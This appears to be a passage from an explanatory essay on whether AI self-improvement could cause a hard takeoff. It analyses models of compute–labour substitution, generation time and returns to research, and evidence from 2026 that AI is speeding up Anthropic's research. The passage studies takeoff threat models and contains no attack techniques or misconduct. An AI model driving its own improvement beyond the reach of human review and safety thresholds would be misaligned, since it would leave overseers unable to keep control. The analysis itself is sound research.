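research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays fixed, if the two start out equal and have equal weights.

| σ | Effect of 1,000 times as much labour | Effect of unlimited labour |
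|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1x | 1x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| 0.9 | 17x | 512x |
| 1 | 32x | no limit |
| 2.58 | 330x | no limit |

The conditions for an explosion follow from the last column. If σ is above 1, labour can eventually replace compute, and an explosion still requires r to be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r times labour's weight must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must be above 2. If σ is below 1, there is a limit to what extra labour can add, and an explosion requires β to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion by themselves. They conclude that a software-only explosion requires labour to readily replace compute and self-improvement to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

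These are conditions for growth that accelerates without end, but a hard takeoff doesn't need that. At a σ of 0.9, research effort can grow several hundredfold before reaching a ceiling. At 0.5, the ceiling is only twice the starting level, and a thousand extra copies add little more than ten would.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the rental price of AI chips. Their first version counted raw computing power. The second counted experiments at close to the size of the largest models, assuming that useful experiments must grow as these models do. The two versions gave opposite answers, and mostly still did when checked with different samples and methods.

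| Data or method | σ, counting raw compute | σ, counting frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the main estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from 0. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but using a different measure of compute prices moves the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it.

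A serious weakness of the second version is its assumption that every company's research compute was one-third of its training compute in every year. Whitfill and Wu based this ratio on one report of how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. The assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they admit that the second version's estimate in particular could be badly wrong. In its favour, they point out that adding model size to the calculation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. This test is weak too, because they calculated research compute from training compute. We can't learn much about an AGI from either estimate, but the disagreement between them shows that the important question is whether small experiments are good enough.

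If an AGI could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, it could run ten times as many on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to learn from smaller experiments stays constant. Gundlach and colleagues found that the best algorithms show their value mainly at large scale, which suggests that small experiments are often misleading. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute, so capability stops growing on fixed hardware however good the algorithms become.

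They also reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because companies kept buying more chips, which made those algorithms the useful ones to look for. An AGI that could not get more chips would have good reason to look for algorithms that make better use of its existing chips, as some university laboratories do now. This is a good reason not to treat the historical pattern as a law, but nobody knows how many of these more efficient algorithms there are to find.

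### Generation time

In the standard model, software efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time whenever r is above 1. With β at 0.4, this takes 23 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, and notes that a model can be useful if it fits for many doublings before it fails. But he attributes the infinity to a simplification: the equation feeds every tiny gain back into the research immediately. A real AGI has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research.

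Infinite growth is much harder to get once a model includes this generation time. If each round takes at least a day, only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite however large the gains are. Software efficiency can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. Halving each time is fast enough, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 example of computers that speed up their own designers. Rounds of 12 months, 6 months, 4 months and 3 months, with the nth round lasting 12/n months, also shrink towards zero, but not fast enough, because their total time grows without limit.

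Ord proves that the only other requirement is that the gains add up to an unlimited amount, so they don't have to get bigger. A system that gains one point per round reaches infinity in a finite time if its rounds shorten fast enough. If the rounds shorten too slowly, even a system that multiplies its score by a huge and rising factor each round won't get there in a finite time.

Growth can therefore be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date, a possibility Ord thinks most economic models miss. Suppose a system's score starts at 2 and is squared every year. It goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has more than 300 digits. This is far faster than any exponential, but the score is finite on every date. Such growth is impossible in the standard equation, where anything faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that it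 can occur in a narrow range of more general equations. If there is a minimum generation time, all faster-than-exponential growth is of this kind.

For a hard takeoff, the presence of an asymptote matters less than it may seem. In the case with an r of 1.5, if gains feed back only once a month and the initial rate stays the same, software efficiency grows about 3,300-fold in 23 months, compared with about 40 billion-fold under the continuous equation. The monthly delay removes the explosion at the end, but it postpones the first thousandfold gain by only five months, from month 17 to month 22.

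Longer generation times matter more. Ord lists feedback loops that take seconds (redesigning a scaffold), months (redesigning the main training run) and decades (replacing the machines that print chips). He expects the quickest ones to run out of improvements soon, because they change so little of the system. If an AGI doubles the efficiency of its training software, it can train an equally good successor in half the time or a better one in the same time, but not both. Shortening a three-month training run to one day takes about six and a half doublings, none of which make the successor more capable.

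Ord finds it plausible that an explosion would go through phases. First, AI would take over more of the research and shorten the loop, so the growth rate would rise. Once the loop reached its minimum length, growth would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until the software approached some limit. If so, an r above 1 would describe only the first phase. He also shows that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth will reach infinity, since returns may differ beyond that range. Estimates of r from the past decade have the same limitation, because they cover a small part of the distance from human-level AI to something far beyond it.

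### Thorstad's objection and the returns on cognitive reinvestment

Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions lack support. The claim that a system could improve by orders of magnitude in a short time is extraordinary, he says, and needs correspondingly good evidence. He then gives reasons to expect growth to slow. His best-known example, from work by economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

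The example counts less against an explosion than it appears to. Research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, during about four decades in which chip density doubled some twenty times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of density, which gives an r of roughly 5. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to stop growth from accelerating if the chips had been doing the research. The standard model already includes Thorstad's general point that ideas get harder to find as β, and the dispute is about how β compares with λ.

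Thorstad also points out that huge increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in abilities such as chess. As with Benthall's linear growth, whether the gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. Ord notes that an Elo rating, the usual measure in chess, is a logarithm of playing strength. If a program gains 50 Elo points a year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially.

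His objection from bottlenecks is harder to answer, because the evidence on σ is so poor and compute isn't the only possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues describe an AI that can improve only some of the processes it depends on. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power, and AI eliminates the computing power that one of them needs. Overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving, as Amdahl's law implies. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster, and less with new architectures. Progress might then come in spurts, each ending when the easy part is done.

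Thorstad is right that nobody has shown that r stays above 1 over the many doublings a hard takeoff would need. But his arguments don't show that it falls below 1, and the estimates are too uncertain for either side to be very confident.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky framed the issue more broadly. He identified the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much intelligence a system gains by using what it has to produce more. The gain may come from running more copies, running them faster or improving their design. The standard model mainly covers running more copies. Ord remarks that the model describes an explosion of labour or efficiency rather than intelligence, and that it may understate what could happen because an AGI could also work on becoming cleverer.

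Yudkowsky drew some of his evidence from human evolution. Brains use a lot of energy, but our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, so the benefits of extra intelligence must have continued to outweigh the energy it required. This suggests that returns didn't fall sharply as brains grew. But the evidence bears only indirectly on AI research, because evolution favored those brains for helping our ancestors survive and reproduce, not for designing better brains.

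### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues include better designs by adding AI capability to the loop. Growth accelerates by itself if

(return to research) × (gain in research effort from more capable AI) × (gain in capability from better software) > 1

with each term as a percentage response to a 1 percent change. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the single scale that Ho and colleagues built from many benchmarks. With a return to research of 1, the condition is that a one-point rise on the index makes research effort at least 15 percent more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive than its predecessor did.

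The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI help with engineering. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that estimate, but even if it was right, productivity rose only about 9 percent per point. Staff would have had to be more than nine times as productive to reach the threshold. The 9 percent is an average, however, and recent points probably raised productivity more than early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out that it will pass the threshold soon.

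A test by METR gives a reason to expect lower returns from running more agents. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train in the fastest time. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but they had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars of computing. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, and its returns fell much more slowly as spending rose. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, but they resemble the evolutionary coding runs that had a few early gains and then a long plateau.

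Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures more directly how much of the company's research AI does, on a scale from AL0 (AI has no part in a task) to AL5 (AI works with no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work involves at least close collaboration with Claude, and none has reached AL5.

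The index has risen very fast, but it measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If the 26 percent took no time and nothing else changed, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude study how people and AI did them, and had a separate Claude model rate AI's contribution. People outside the company can't easily check these ratings.

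Anthropic has also committed to specific safety steps if AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August 2026 it reported that it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then let METR examine its internal data for 11 weeks. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on easily measured tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI caused about 80 percent of the speed-up. It ruled out extra computing power as the explanation, and thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't have sustained it for so long.

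This newer finding makes the August statement look out of date. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, thinks Anthropic already has.

The case for the 80 percent is hard to assess because Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the public version. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, was about to sell shares to the public, and withheld the evidence METR found most useful. This doesn't show that METR was wrong, but readers have to rely on its judgement. The twofold speed-up is better supported, since METR saw test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three it hadn't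 released.

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress, it must have sped up the research itself by more than a factor of two, because AI help doesn't directly give a company more chips or data, which also contribute to progress (Linch, 2026, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*). Suppose software and hardware had each been responsible for half of Anthropic's progress. Software would then have to improve three times as fast to double the total, which would take about six times as much effective research labour with λ at 0.6. Some employees informally put their own productivity gain as high as twelvefold, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*, but METR warned against treating these figures as firm evidence.

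At the rates in the previous section, a twofold speed-up would cut the time for a thousandfold gain from two years to one, which is not a hard takeoff. For a hard takeoff, the acceleration has to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop it. But 80,000 Hours describes the scores as following a line that became about twice as steep in October 2025. If the line has been straight since then, AI gave research one large boost, whereas a self-sustaining loop would keep making the line steeper. A year of noisy scores may not be enough to tell the two apart.

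Human judgement may be a bottleneck. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code at Anthropic that human review has become the constraint. AI systems may not be ready to take over that judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which drew on four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in coming up with good ideas and in carrying them out. Four attempts are weak evidence of how often AI research fails. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for models from 2025.

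None of this evidence comes from a laboratory with fixed hardware. METR may be right that extra chips didn't cause Anthropic's speed-up, but the speed-up could still have required them, because more researchers need more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies test this by randomly varying how much labour and compute research teams get. Using AI agents for some of the labour could make this cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.
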